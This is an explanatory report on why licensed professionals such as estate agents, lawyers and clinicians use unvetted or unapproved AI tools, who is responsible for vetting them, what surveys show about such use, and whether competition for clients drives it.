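# Competition among licensed professionals and the use of unvetted AI tools

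## Who checks the AI tools that licensed professionals use

Licensed professionals, such as lawyers, doctors, accountants, estate agents, insurance brokers and financial advisers, need a licence or registration to do their work and can lose it for misconduct. Many now use AI tools, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft letters, summarise files or describe a house for sale. Some of these tools were provided by an employer that had examined them first, while others were ones the professionals found and signed up for themselves. People disagree about whether competition for clients pushes professionals towards unexamined tools, and about who should stop them from using those tools.

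### Licences and commission

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, defines a licence as a legal authority to work in an occupation, awarded by a government agency. Certifications come from private bodies and attest to skill. By the Bureau's figures, 21.6% of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, had a licence in 2025. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations, and 14.7% in sales, which includes estate agents. An error can be more serious for licensed workers because they may lose the right to work. This could happen to an estate agent who publishes a false description of a house, whereas a copywriter who did the same might lose a customer.

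A hospital doctor or a junior lawyer at a large firm usually draws a salary and works on the employer's computer, with software the employer has installed. Most American estate agents are independent contractors, meaning self-employed people who sell their services through a firm (a brokerage). They work under a broker, whose own licence permits running a brokerage, but the broker does not employ them. In *Licensed real estate agents*, the IRS, the US tax authority, treats agents as self-employed if substantially all their pay depends on sales or other output rather than hours worked, and a written contract states that they are not employees for federal tax purposes. RISMedia, a property trade publisher, reports from the 2026 member survey of the National Association of Realtors, a US estate agents' association, that 86% of members are independent contractors at their firm.

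Working on commission makes real estate agents' income uneven. According to the National Association of Realtors' *The Feature Sheet 2026 Member Profile* (2026), the typical member completed nine "transaction sides" in 2025, where a side means representing either the buyer or the seller in one sale. Median gross income from property work was $59,200, and $8,000 for members with two years' experience or less. An agent with nine sides a year who loses one client to a rival loses about a ninth of the year's work, while a salaried accountant whose firm loses a client will normally get the same pay that month.

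A broker remains responsible for agents who work as contractors. The Kansas Real Estate Commission, which licenses agents in that state, holds the broker ultimately responsible for everyone in the firm and requires agents' pay to pass through the broker. American securities firms have a similar legal duty to oversee their licensed people. *3110. Supervision*, a rule of FINRA, the body that oversees those firms, requires each firm to have a system for supervising every "associated person" and leaves final responsibility with the firm. A brokerage may therefore have to answer for the conduct of people who use their own laptops and set their own hours.

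Some firms may also worry that supervising contractors closely will legally make them employees. The federal tax rule largely removes that worry for US estate agents. Before 1983, officials decided each agent's status individually by asking how much control the firm had, but the present rule replaced that test with fixed conditions (Social Security Administration, 2011). The worry has more substance elsewhere. The law firm Proskauer warns, in a drafting note to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy*, that training from an employer is typically one factor in deciding who counts as an employee, but that AI training given to all workers may not be enough to change a worker's status.

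### Who is in a position to check

The firm is the obvious candidate to check AI tools because it can sign a contract with the AI company, keep a list of permitted tools and discipline people who ignore it. The National Association of Realtors' *AI Use Policy Template* (2026), a model policy that brokerages may adapt, would have each brokerage name an "AI Oversight Lead" who reviews tools and maintains the list. The policy would also cover contractors whenever they do business for the brokerage. Few brokerages may have such a policy yet. WAV Group's *Here Is Your Free Brokerage AI Policy Kit* (2026) reports that almost none of its client brokerages have a formal, published AI policy, but this evidence comes from one consultancy's account of its own clients and includes no count.

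Licensing bodies, which grant and withdraw the right to practise, have mostly told licensees that checking AI tools is their own duty, though the bodies could in principle test products themselves. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026), addressed to some 434,000 licensees, places responsibility for an AI tool's errors on the licensee and the responsible broker, "not the technology provider", and recommends no particular products. The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Real Estate Licensees* (2026) likewise leaves licensees' legal duties unchanged, and the Commission notes that its guidelines are not rules. New Zealand's real estate regulator, REA, encourages agencies in its *Generative AI guidance* to have an AI policy and warns that blaming the tool will be no defence.

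Professional associations mostly supply templates and other documents. The Law Society of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools* page offers solicitors' firms a worksheet for assessing an AI supplier. The Realtors' template comes with a disclaimer that nobody may rely on it as legal advice. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value and inspect property, is an exception because it also regulates its members and the firms on its register. Its AI standard has bound them since 9 March 2026.

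Insurers have an interest in how professionals use AI because they pay when a professional's mistake harms a client. Lawyers Mutual, which insures lawyers against malpractice claims, urges law firms to adopt an AI policy. An insurer could also require an AI policy as a condition of coverage, which would reach small practices that no supervisor visits.

That leaves the AI company, which knows more than anyone else about what its product does with the text users enter, but is also the seller. A brokerage negotiating for two hundred agents can ask the company to accept conditions, while a single agent opening a free account must accept the standard terms or not use the product.

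### What vetting consists of

From here on, vetting means checking a tool's accuracy, data handling and record-keeping before use, and establishing who is accountable for its errors. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the text of the RICS standard, gives the fullest account of how to do this. The standard applies to AI output that materially affects the service, such as a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on.

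The firm must first record in writing why AI is the right tool for the job, having considered the alternatives, the data risks and the likely errors. Before buying, it must send the supplier written questions on matters including compliance with data and confidentiality law, the accuracy and diversity of the training data and any known gaps in it, and the extent of the supplier's liability. The firm must also record how far anybody has tested the system in practice. If the supplier answers poorly or not at all, the firm may still go ahead, but it must identify the resulting risks and enter them in a risk register, which responsible staff review at least every quarter. Nobody may upload private or confidential client data without the written consent of the people affected and reasonable steps to satisfy the firm that the system is safe for it.

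The securities industry gives more attention to record-keeping. FINRA (2025) suggests, without creating new obligations, that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model was in use and when, and writing contracts that keep customers' sensitive information out of a supplier's open-source AI tools. Tracking versions matters because a check on one version may not apply to the next. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations, reports complaints from managers that suppliers change the underlying model whenever they like. The RICS standard addresses this by requiring a review date for every system.

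Vetting a tool is a separate job from reviewing its output. A well-vetted chatbot will still produce some false statements, and a careful reader can catch errors from an unvetted one. But reviewing a draft can't retrieve a client's bank details from a server, so review provides a second check on accuracy but mostly not on how the tool handles data.

An unvetted tool is one that nobody responsible for the work has checked in this way, whether or not a firm exists to do the checking. Unapproved use, which many writers call "shadow AI", is the use of an AI tool for work without the approval of the organisation a person works for or through. The two often coincide, but a brokerage can approve a product without checking it, because the managing broker likes it. Every agent's use is then approved, though the tool is still unvetted.

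### Four situations, one listing

Suppose a new client who wants to sell her house gives an estate agent an inspection report, her original purchase contract, and a mortgage statement. The agent copies all three into a chatbot and asks for a 150-word description for the multiple listing service, the shared database where agents advertise homes to one another.

The draft may be excellent, or it may include a bedroom or a boat slip that does not exist. Florida Realtors' *AI can improve the pitch but undermine the transaction* (2026) gives both errors as examples. The draft may also describe the house as perfect for a young professional couple, a phrase the Realtors' template lists as prohibited because US fair housing law protects families with children. These risks exist whichever account the agent used, and the agent is responsible for them in both California and New Zealand. The situations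 differ in what happens to the folder and whether anyone else could have stepped in.

In the simplest case, the brokerage has a list of approved tools and this chatbot is not on it. Under the Realtors' template, the severity of an infraction depends more on the data than on the tool. Uploading transaction records to an unapproved tool is a severe infraction, which can end the agent's contract and lead to a report to the state licensing authority. If the agent had typed in only the number of rooms and the size of the garden, the result would probably have been a warning and some retraining, since the template treats using unapproved tools for "nonsensitive tasks" as a minor matter. However, the association doesn't want brokers to start with punishment. In *AI's Current Iteration Poses Higher Risk and Reward for Brokers*, it passes on the advice to find out what agents are using, then either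 move them to an approved tool or let them carry on within the policy.

An agent whose brokerage has approved the chatbot and pays for a business subscription might still log in to a personal account at home. The software may be nearly identical and the listing just as good, but the contract is different. The template calls for supplier contracts that forbid training on client data and set terms for retention, deletion and notice of breaches. Those contracts don't cover a consumer account, which runs on the provider's standard terms. Many consumer tools store what users type or use it to improve the model, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Why Every Brokerage Needs an AI Use Policy*. The firm's vetting covered the contract as well as the software, so it doesn't extend to the agent's personal account.

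The agent might instead use the business account, as the firm wishes, and still break the rules. The template forbids entering a client's full financial records into any AI tool, including approved ones, so the agent should not upload a detailed mortgage statement. It also forbids asking the chatbot for an asking price and passing the figure to the seller without forming a view of it. A manager in the Australian interviews described this pattern, in which staff used approved technology, on data they had permission to see, in ways nobody had assessed. Several managers also told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers had switched on AI features in software the organisation already used before anyone had reviewed them, so a worker could use unreviewed AI without doing anything unusual.

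Finally, the agent may be a broker who works alone. She has no list of approved tools to consult and no policy to break, but the client's papers are as exposed as they were in the plainest situation. Clio's *State Bar Ethics Rules on AI* notes that in a large law firm an IT department vets tools and negotiates agreements before a lawyer sees them, while a lawyer in solo practice does all the vetting. Clio sells software to law firms and so gains from such worries, but the observation holds regardless. The State Bar of Arizona's *GenAI Tool Evaluation Checklist for Legal Practice* makes separate provision for solo practitioners. A lone broker could reasonably start with the California advisory's questions about what data the tool collects, how long the company keeps it, who else receives it and what protects it. If she also tried the tool on a few old listings whose facts she knew, and settled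 what records to keep and who would bear the cost of a mistake, she would have fully vetted it. She is unlikely, however, to get a large AI company to answer a letter about its training data.

Surveys tend to group these situations together because each survey asks about something slightly different. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects several well-known results. One survey counted people who bring their own AI tools to work, and another asked separately about breaking the employer's policy and about using free public tools. The estate agent would be counted in only some of these surveys.

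| Situation | Brings own tool? | Breaks employer's policy? | Uses a free public tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool the firm has not approved | Yes | Yes, if a policy exists | Often |
| Approved product, personal account | Depends how the person reads the question | Yes, if the policy covers accounts | Often |
| Approved tool, forbidden task | No | Yes, if the person knows the rule | No |
| Sole practitioner | Yes | No policy to break | Often |

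The share of people who bring their own tools therefore does not measure how many break their firm's rules, and the rate of rule-breaking may be low only because few firms have rules.

### What is in dispute

People disagree about why licensed professionals use unvetted tools. One explanation is competition. An agent on commission who answers an enquiry in two minutes takes the client from one who answers the next day, so once some agents work that way, the rest must follow, whether or not the tool has been checked. The other explanation is that people have too much to write, the free chatbot writes well, and their employer has taken a year to approve anything. If slow employers are the cause, unapproved use should fall a good deal once a firm supplies a decent approved tool, and salaried staff should be as likely to use unapproved tools as people on commission. If competition is the cause,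 people on commission should use them more, and some would continue even after getting an approved tool, to gain an edge over colleagues who have the same one.

The other disagreement is about who should be required to prevent it. Regulators in California, Mississippi and New Zealand start from existing duties, which make the licensee responsible for the work and, in California, the broker responsible for supervising it. RICS has written specific obligations and put most of them on firms. Rules for firms do little for the client of a broker who works alone, while rules for individuals require someone with nine sales a year to assess a product whose maker may not answer questions. Neither approach places much responsibility on the AI company, the only party that can change how the tool handles what people type into it.

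## What surveys show about unapproved use

Since December 2025, three surveys have asked professionals whether they use AI tools that their organisation has not approved. The share who said they did was 17% in a sample of American hospital staff, 34% in a worldwide sample from law, tax and related fields, and 59% in a small sample of British legal staff. Companies that sell AI products to the same professions paid for all three surveys. Most other surveys asked only whether people use AI at all, which does not measure unapproved use, since a lawyer can use AI heavily without breaking any rule if her firm has bought and tested the tool.

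### Surveys of unapproved use

Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* has the widest sample. The company, which publishes legal and tax information and sells an AI assistant called CoCounsel, surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. They worked in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, some in private firms and others in the in-house departments of companies and governments. The company reports that 34% of them use AI tools their organisation "hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see".

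That wording combines two conditions, lack of formal approval and concealment. A tax adviser who uses ChatGPT openly, with a manager who doesn't mind, meets only the first, so he might reasonably have answered no if the questionnaire used the same words. The 34% covers all the fields together, so it doesn't show whether accountants do this more than lawyers. It also includes people who may not need a licence, such as compliance and trade staff. LegalTech Monitor (2026), a legal technology news site, reports that the share was 41% among those who find their organisation slow on AI.

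The evidence for healthcare is an online survey of 518 people in American hospitals and health systems in December 2025. The polling firm CITE Research ran it for Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software and AI tools for healthcare. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) counts 256 of the respondents as providers, meaning people who treat patients, and 262 as administrators. Across both groups, 17%, or about 88 people, admitted to using an unauthorised AI tool at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gives the split as 15% of doctors and 19% of administrators. Hospital administrators mostly need no licence, so the relevant figure for licensed professionals is 15%, or about 38 clinicians. Being new to the job made little difference, since the share among providers with less than five years' experience was 14%.

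Reports of this survey often also quote the 40% of respondents who had come across an unauthorised tool at work. According to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*, these people did not use the tool, so Fierce Healthcare could add them to the 17% and reach 57%. The 40% is a poor guide to how many people use unauthorised tools, because when one nurse opens a personal ChatGPT account at a shared desk, nineteen colleagues on the ward may see it.

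It is also unclear how many used the tools on patients. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports in its press release that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare takes this to mean one in ten of all respondents, which would be more than half of those who admitted any use. It could also mean one in ten of those who admitted use, or about nine people.

The highest figure comes from Access Legal, which sells software to British law firms. In April 2026 the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 200 UK legal professionals for Access Legal, half of them firm leaders and half practitioners. *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (Legal Support Network, 2026) reports that 59% of fee earners (solicitors, legal executives and paralegals) admitted to using unapproved AI applications, "like the free version of ChatGPT", for client work. This question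 was narrower than Wolters Kluwer's, which asked about AI tools in the workplace, so broader wording does not explain the much higher figure.

The sample may explain some of it. Today's Family Lawyer's *Survey reveals widespread use of unauthorised and open source AI* applies the 59% to all 200 respondents, but the sponsor's account applies it to fee earners, which probably means the 100 practitioners. Even if Censuswide had picked those 100 at random, chance could have moved the result by about ten points either way. The release also gives separate figures of 57% for solicitors and 71% for paralegals, but not the size of either group. Those percentages would fit a sample of 86 solicitors and 14 paralegals, in which the 71% would be ten people. Paralegals don't need a licence in the UK, so the 57% is the better figure for licensed lawyers.

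Of the leaders Access Legal surveyed, 68% said they had full visibility of AI use at their firm and believed they faced "zero risk" of unapproved use. The leaders and fee earners may have come from different firms, so the results don't show that any particular leader was wrong. But most leaders can be right only if the fee earners who admit to unapproved use cluster in the remaining third of firms. Asking managers is therefore unlikely to give a good estimate of unapproved use.

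### Surveys of any use

The best-documented survey covers estate agents. For the *2025 REALTORS® Technology Survey* (Marroquin, 2025), the National Association of Realtors invited a random sample of 49,233 active members in July 2025 and received 1,241 usable replies. The share who reported using AI varied with the question. When members ticked the emerging technologies they currently used, from a list that also included robotics and cryptocurrency, 41% ticked AI. When asked which AI tools they had used, 58% named ChatGPT. When asked how often they had used AI in their business over the past year, 32% chose "have not actively tried", which leaves 68% who had. The 41% figure may be lower because agents who only occasionally ask ChatGPT to polish a paragraph don't think of themselves as current users of an emerging technology.

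None of these results shows whether a broker had approved the tool. The association also asked agents who had supplied nine kinds of technology. In response, 39% said their broker had provided their transaction software, and 48% said they had bought their own cloud storage. Agents evidently buy some of the software that holds their files, but the question did not cover chatbots, so it does not show how many agents buy those themselves.

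In the 2026 edition, 23% of agents used AI daily, 25% used it weekly, and 12% did not use it and had no plans to, according to Catarevas (2026), in *AI, New Tech Resetting the Client Experience for the Better*. Catarevas presents the 12% as a fall from 32% the previous year, but the two answers aren't equivalent, because an agent who had never tried AI but planned to would count only towards the 32%. Daily use is easier to compare, and it rose only from 20% to 23%. The National Association of Realtors' *REALTORS® Technology Report* (2026) lists the most common uses as writing listing descriptions (75% of AI users), social media posts (56%) and emails (52%), which can need little confidential information. Summarising documents usually needs more, and Catarevas reports that 27% of AI users do this.

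In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the academic economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) track the share of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs. In real estate, rental and leasing, it was 42.2% in the second quarter of 2025 and 56.5% a year later. The sector includes many people who are not estate agents, such as car-hire staff, but the 2025 figure is close to the association's 41%. A survey by RPR, the association's property-data subsidiary, found that 82% of respondents used AI, but only 225 members took part.

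The surveys of insurance brokers count agencies as well as people. In February 2026 the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America, an American trade association known as the Big "I", published results from a survey it had emailed to member agencies. The Big "I"'s *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* (2026) gives no sample size. In the survey, 45% reported using ChatGPT or another public chatbot, and 31% said they were not currently using AI. Another question showed that 55% had no written AI policy, 23% were working on one, and 13% had one in place. An article with the same title in the association's *IA Magazine* (2026) adds that in 42% of cases staff mostly learn new technology from one another.

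An agency that uses ChatGPT may have only one employee who does. The insurer Liberty Mutual surveyed 1,242 independent agencies for a 2025 study and found that, on average, 16% of agency employees used AI for work weekly and 8% daily. According to Insurance Journal's *AI for Agents* (2025), Liberty Mutual also warned agency owners in the study that staff may be using AI tools the agency has never officially introduced, but gave no figure for how common this was.

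InvestmentNews' *Advisors warm to AI, but still have trust issues* (2026) also gives no figure for use without approval. It reports on a survey of 301 American financial advisers that FUSE Research Network conducted for Advisor360, which sells software to wealth-management firms. In the survey, 74% thought generative AI was already helping their practice. The shares for particular tasks were far lower, at 31% for producing meeting summaries and 28% for updating client records. Asked what kept them from using AI tools, 55% cited compliance, cybersecurity and regulatory hurdles. That could mean that advisers obey their compliance departments, or that many would like a tool they are not allowed to have. Half of the advisers worked at firms managing $65 billion or more, so we can learn little from the sample about those in small practices.

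More surveys cover lawyers than any other licensed profession. The State Bar of Texas, which lawyers must join to practise in the state, is one of the few survey sponsors with no AI product to sell. Its *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents used AI, up from 30% in 2024. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT (about 39% of all respondents), and only 30% had the most popular specialist legal tool.

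Many of the other legal surveys come from companies that sell technology to lawyers, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) names Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am among them. 8am's 2026 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals found 69% using general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Heidrick's *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (2026), a sponsored article on the District of Columbia Bar's website, reports that only 9% of firms had a written policy that they actively enforced. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on responses from more than 700 lawyers. In Britain, the Law Gazette reports AI use of 89% in Clio's survey of more than 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland, and 61% in a LexisNexis survey. Of the AI users in the LexisNexis survey, 49% relied only on general tools. They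 made up about 30% of all lawyers surveyed, though some will have had their firm's permission.

Surveys mostly include accountants within larger groups. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. Of these, 57% used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 40% said their organisation was using generative AI. Among AI users in tax and accounting, 53% used it to prepare tax returns, which almost always involves client data.

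The difference between 57% and 40% gives another rough estimate of unapproved use. Even if everyone whose organisation used AI also used a public tool personally, 17% of the sample would be using public tools without reporting that their organisation had adopted AI. A manager may have informally allowed some of them to do so, and others may not know what their organisation has adopted. The 17% cannot replace a direct question about unapproved use, but it makes the company's figure of 34% look plausible.

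### What weakens the figures

The three sponsors that measured unapproved use all sell a remedy for it. Thomson Reuters tells its readers that general-purpose tools are not good enough for such work. It also warns firms that 78% of corporate clients consider AI-enabled quality improvements very important or essential, which gives firms another reason to buy its products. LegalTech Monitor remarks that the findings closely match the company's marketing of CoCounsel. Wolters Kluwer concludes that clinicians should use only purpose-built systems. Access Legal says in its release that half of fee earners want AI inside their case-management system, which is the kind of product it sells. Two of the surveys used outside polling firms, which gives some protection against invented answers, but a sponsor can still choose the questions and decide which results to publicise.

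It is hard to say how much the sponsors' commercial interests distort the numbers. For any use of AI, LexisNexis's 61% is almost the same as the Texas bar's 62%, while the Bloomberg and Clio figures are more than twenty points higher, although these surveys covered different places and asked different questions. No such comparison is possible for unapproved use, because all the surveys above come from sponsors with something to sell.

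Low response rates are a separate problem. Only 2.5% of the people invited to the Realtors' survey replied, 1,241 in all. The association's margin of error of 2.78 points accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that those who replied resemble those who did not. If only 40% of the members who did not reply had used ChatGPT, the share among everyone invited would be just over 40%, not the published 58%. People who like technology are probably more willing to fill in an online form about it, which would make the published figure too high. Unlike the association, Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and Access Legal report how many people answered but not how many they approached.

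Reluctance to admit breaking rules, by contrast, lowers the reported figures. A clinician or solicitor who admits to unapproved use could lose a job, and perhaps a licence, and may not trust a pollster's promise of anonymity. Access Legal published its results weeks after a British tribunal had treated such use as a breach of client confidentiality that firms should report. Even so, 59% admitted it, which suggests either that they trusted the pollster or that few of them had taken in the ruling.

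Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless work habits and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus a fifth item, such as having used an AI tool without the employer's approval. Nobody reveals which items apply to them, but an average of 2.0 in the first half and 2.4 in the second implies that about 40% have used an unapproved tool. The published descriptions of the three surveys of unapproved use don't mention this method, and their results appear to come from direct questions.

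People may also answer wrongly because they don't know the rules. Wolters Kluwer reports that only 29% of providers were aware of the main AI policies at their organisation. Someone who has never heard of the list of approved tools may use a chatbot that isn't on it and still report no unapproved use. Where the employer has no policy, as in 55% of the Big "I" agencies, some people will assume that AI tools are allowed and others will assume that they aren't. It isn't clear whether these errors raise or lower the totals.

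Few survey respondents admit unapproved use, which matters most when a survey's sponsor explains their motives. Wolters Kluwer reports that 26% of the providers who had used unapproved tools did so out of curiosity or to experiment, compared with 10% of the administrators. These percentages represent roughly ten providers and five administrators, so a handful of different answers would remove the gap.

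The figures also become outdated quickly. According to the company 8am, the use of general-purpose AI among legal professionals more than doubled in a year. Unapproved use in hospitals may also have grown since the Wolters Kluwer survey of December 2025, or it may have fallen if hospitals have since supplied approved tools.

### The range the evidence supports

In a survey of 256 hospital clinicians in the United States, about 15% admitted to using unapproved AI tools, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11% to 19% because of sampling error alone. The best available estimate for mixed groups in law, tax and compliance is a third. Probably around half or more of British fee earners have used unapproved tools on client work, but this estimate comes from a survey of about 100 people whose sponsor had a product to sell. Averaging these figures would be misleading because the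 surveys asked different groups different questions. Unapproved use is unlikely to be rare in any of the groups surveyed, but the results don't show that most licensed professionals do it.

The table sets out what the surveys above measured for each profession. A dash means that none of them reports a figure.

| Profession | Any use of AI | Unapproved use |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians (US) | More than half of health workers, including administrators, use it often | 15% |
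| Lawyers | 61% to 89% | 57% of UK solicitors, in one small sample |
| Accountants and tax advisers | 57% use public tools, in a mixed sample | 34%, in a mixed sample |
| Estate agents (US) | 41% to 68% in July 2025, depending on the question | – |
| Insurance agencies (US) | 45% use public chatbots | – |
| Financial advisers (US) | 31% for meeting summaries | – |
| Therapists | – | – |
| Mortgage brokers | – | – |

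The surveys that measured unapproved use mostly covered people in hospitals, law firms and corporate departments, many of whom are salaried. The groups with no survey data include estate agents and many insurance and mortgage brokers, who work on commission. The surveys therefore cannot be used to test one prediction in the dispute about causes, that people on commission use unapproved tools more.

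Adding the usual question about approval to the Realtors' survey would only partly fill the gap, because an agent who isn't subject to a policy could truthfully answer no. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone, including the agent, had checked the tool before a client's papers were entered into it.

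## The view that competition for clients drives unapproved use

On this view, professionals use unvetted tools because they would otherwise lose clients to rivals who use them. The view fits people whose income comes directly from clients or completed deals, such as estate agents, insurance brokers and lawyers who run their own practices. The surveys of unapproved use mostly missed these people, so defenders of the view have to argue from incentives and indirect evidence.

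A real estate agent who uses a chatbot to draft a reply within minutes may get an appointment before rivals have read the message, while any mistake shows up much later. A buyer who learns that the boat slip in the listing doesn't exist will probably complain after the agent has collected the commission, and a seller whose mortgage statement went into a consumer account may never find out. Because part of the loss falls on the buyer, the seller or the supervising broker, the agent has more reason to use the tool than if the whole loss were the agent's own.

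### A worked example

Suppose two estate agents share a town whose sellers pay 100 units of money in fees each year. If both work the same way, each earns 50. If only one uses an unvetted chatbot, that agent earns 70 and the other earns 30. The chatbot saves its user time worth 4 but carries an expected cost of 10, which covers the complaints, fines and lost reputation the agent would personally suffer, weighted by how likely each is.

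If only one agent uses the chatbot, that agent ends the year with 70 + 4 − 10 = 64. If both use it, they split the fees evenly again and each ends with 50 + 4 − 10 = 44. The table gives one agent's result for each combination of choices.

| | Rival does not use it | Rival uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not use it | 50 | 30 |
| Agent uses it | 64 | 44 |

The agent gains 14 by using the chatbot whatever the rival does, getting 64 instead of 50 if the rival doesn't use it and 44 instead of 30 if the rival does. Both agents can work this out, so both use it, and each ends up with 44 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither used it. Promising each other to stop wouldn't help much, because each would still gain 14 by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a rat race, in which each person gains by adopting something that leaves the group worse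 off once everyone has adopted it.

An agent with no rival would collect all 100 in fees with or without the chatbot, and would use it only if the time saved were worth more than the expected cost. Here the time saved is worth 4 and the expected cost is 10, so that agent doesn't use it. An agent with a rival also has 20 in fees at stake, because the chatbot either wins that much from the rival or stops the rival from taking it. That agent would accept an expected cost of up to 24. In this example, competition leads agents to use tools with an expected cost between 4 and 24 that they would otherwise reject.

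To stop the two agents, a licensing body would have to add more than 14 to the expected yearly cost of unapproved use. The fine needed depends on how often the body catches users. If it catches one in fifty each year, the fine must exceed 700, which is seven years of fees from the whole town. If it catches one in five, a fine above 70 is enough. An agent who lost a licence, and with it an income of 50 a year, would lose more than 70 within two years.

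If the saving is 15 instead of 4, there is no rat race. Both agents still use the chatbot, but each ends up with 50 + 15 − 10 = 55, more than before, and an agent with no rival would use it too. A doctor with two hours of notes to write every evening may be in this position. Knowing only that both agents use the chatbot isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

The example also depends heavily on how many clients the tool wins. If a lone user took 55 instead of 70, the chatbot would bring 5 in fees and 4 in time against a cost of 10, and neither agent would use it. A lone user gains only by taking more than 56. There is little evidence on the real figure. Davis (2026), in *Brokerage AI adoption rises, productivity gains remain uneven*, reports that estate agents use AI mainly for marketing and that the heaviest users get most of the gains, so an occasional user may win few extra clients.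 But agents act on what they expect, so one who wrongly believes that a rival's chatbot is about to take a fifth of the town's fees will behave like one who is right.

Total fees are fixed in the example. That assumption seems reasonable for house sales, since few people move because an agent replied quickly, but less so for legal work, where a cheaper service might attract people who would otherwise have gone without a lawyer.

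Economists have modelled similar races in other settings. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) considers academics who use AI to increase the visible output of research assistants competing for doctoral places. In its model, each academic's adoption lowers every other candidate's chances, which leaves the group worse off. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms replace staff with AI because each would be worse off holding back. Workers and owners both lose, and only a tax on automation changes the firms' incentives. Such a tax would work like the penalty of more than 14 above.

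These results are theoretical and depend on their assumptions. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who sell their work through online platforms. It describes workers who adopt AI to avoid being replaced by it, a pattern it presents as a proposition for others to test. However, the freelancers need no licence, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

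### What competition did to other licensed work

Better evidence comes from changes in state prescribing laws. Between 2006 and 2018, nearly a third of US states began to let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with a graduate degree, prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids independently, which gave general practitioners in those states more competition. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) found that these doctors then prescribed more opioids and more anti-anxiety drugs. They also became more likely to prescribe opioids and benzodiazepines to the same patient on the same day, which official guidelines strongly advise against. Fatal overdoses also rose. The increase in prescribing was larger where there were more nurse practitioners per doctor, and doctors in specialties that don't compete with nurse practitioners did not change their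 prescribing.

Currie and colleagues explain this with a model in which a doctor weighs the number of patients against how satisfied the doctor is with each patient's treatment. When patients can easily go elsewhere, doctors lose more by refusing their requests, so they move towards the wishes of the patients most likely to leave. The model predicts that competition improves care where those patients want less treatment than doctors like to give, so it should reduce unnecessary caesarean sections, for example. Competition led to worse prescribing because some patients wanted drugs that their doctors would have preferred to withhold.

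Vehicle testing shows the same pattern. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private garages licensed by New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain it. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, and competition had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave. If estate agents behave similarly, beginners with few clients will be the most tempted to use an unvetted tool.

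Falling income may have an effect of its own. *How Do Financial Conditions Affect Professional Conduct?* (Erel, Ge and Ma, 2025) compared American healthcare providers by how house prices changed where they lived in 2007–2009. Those in the worse-hit half of areas increased their opioid prescriptions in 2010–2012 by about 16% more than the others. The effect was stronger among providers who faced more competition.

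Competition doesn't always lower standards. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition reduces incomes, and with them people's willingness to pay for ethical conduct, but that it may improve conduct in the long run by making societies richer. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. An agent who sells only farms, for example, has less to fear from a rival who replies quickly. But pasting a document into a chatbot probably doesn't feel like wrongdoing to most people, so it may not provoke that response.

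Patients wanted the opioids and drivers wanted the pass certificate, but presumably few clients want their papers put into an unvetted chatbot. The studies therefore support the claim that licensed people bend rules to keep clients, but they do not show whether clients push them to use unvetted AI tools.

### Pressure from corporate clients

Thomson Reuters provides the most direct figures on what clients want. Among corporate clients, meaning companies that buy professional services, 78% called AI-enabled quality improvements very important or essential, but only 6% said that most or all of their providers deliver them. Of the same clients, 32% had already reconsidered their relationships with firms they felt were falling behind, or planned to within 12 months. A third of those, or about 11% of corporate clients, estimated that more than $1 million of annual work was at risk.

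A law firm partner could lose a great deal of money if these clients left. But reconsidering a firm is easier than replacing it, and the company that published the figures sells AI to these firms. The 6% figure also weakens the threat. If hardly any client gets these improvements from most of its providers, a firm without them is like most of its rivals, and an unhappy client may struggle to find a better firm.

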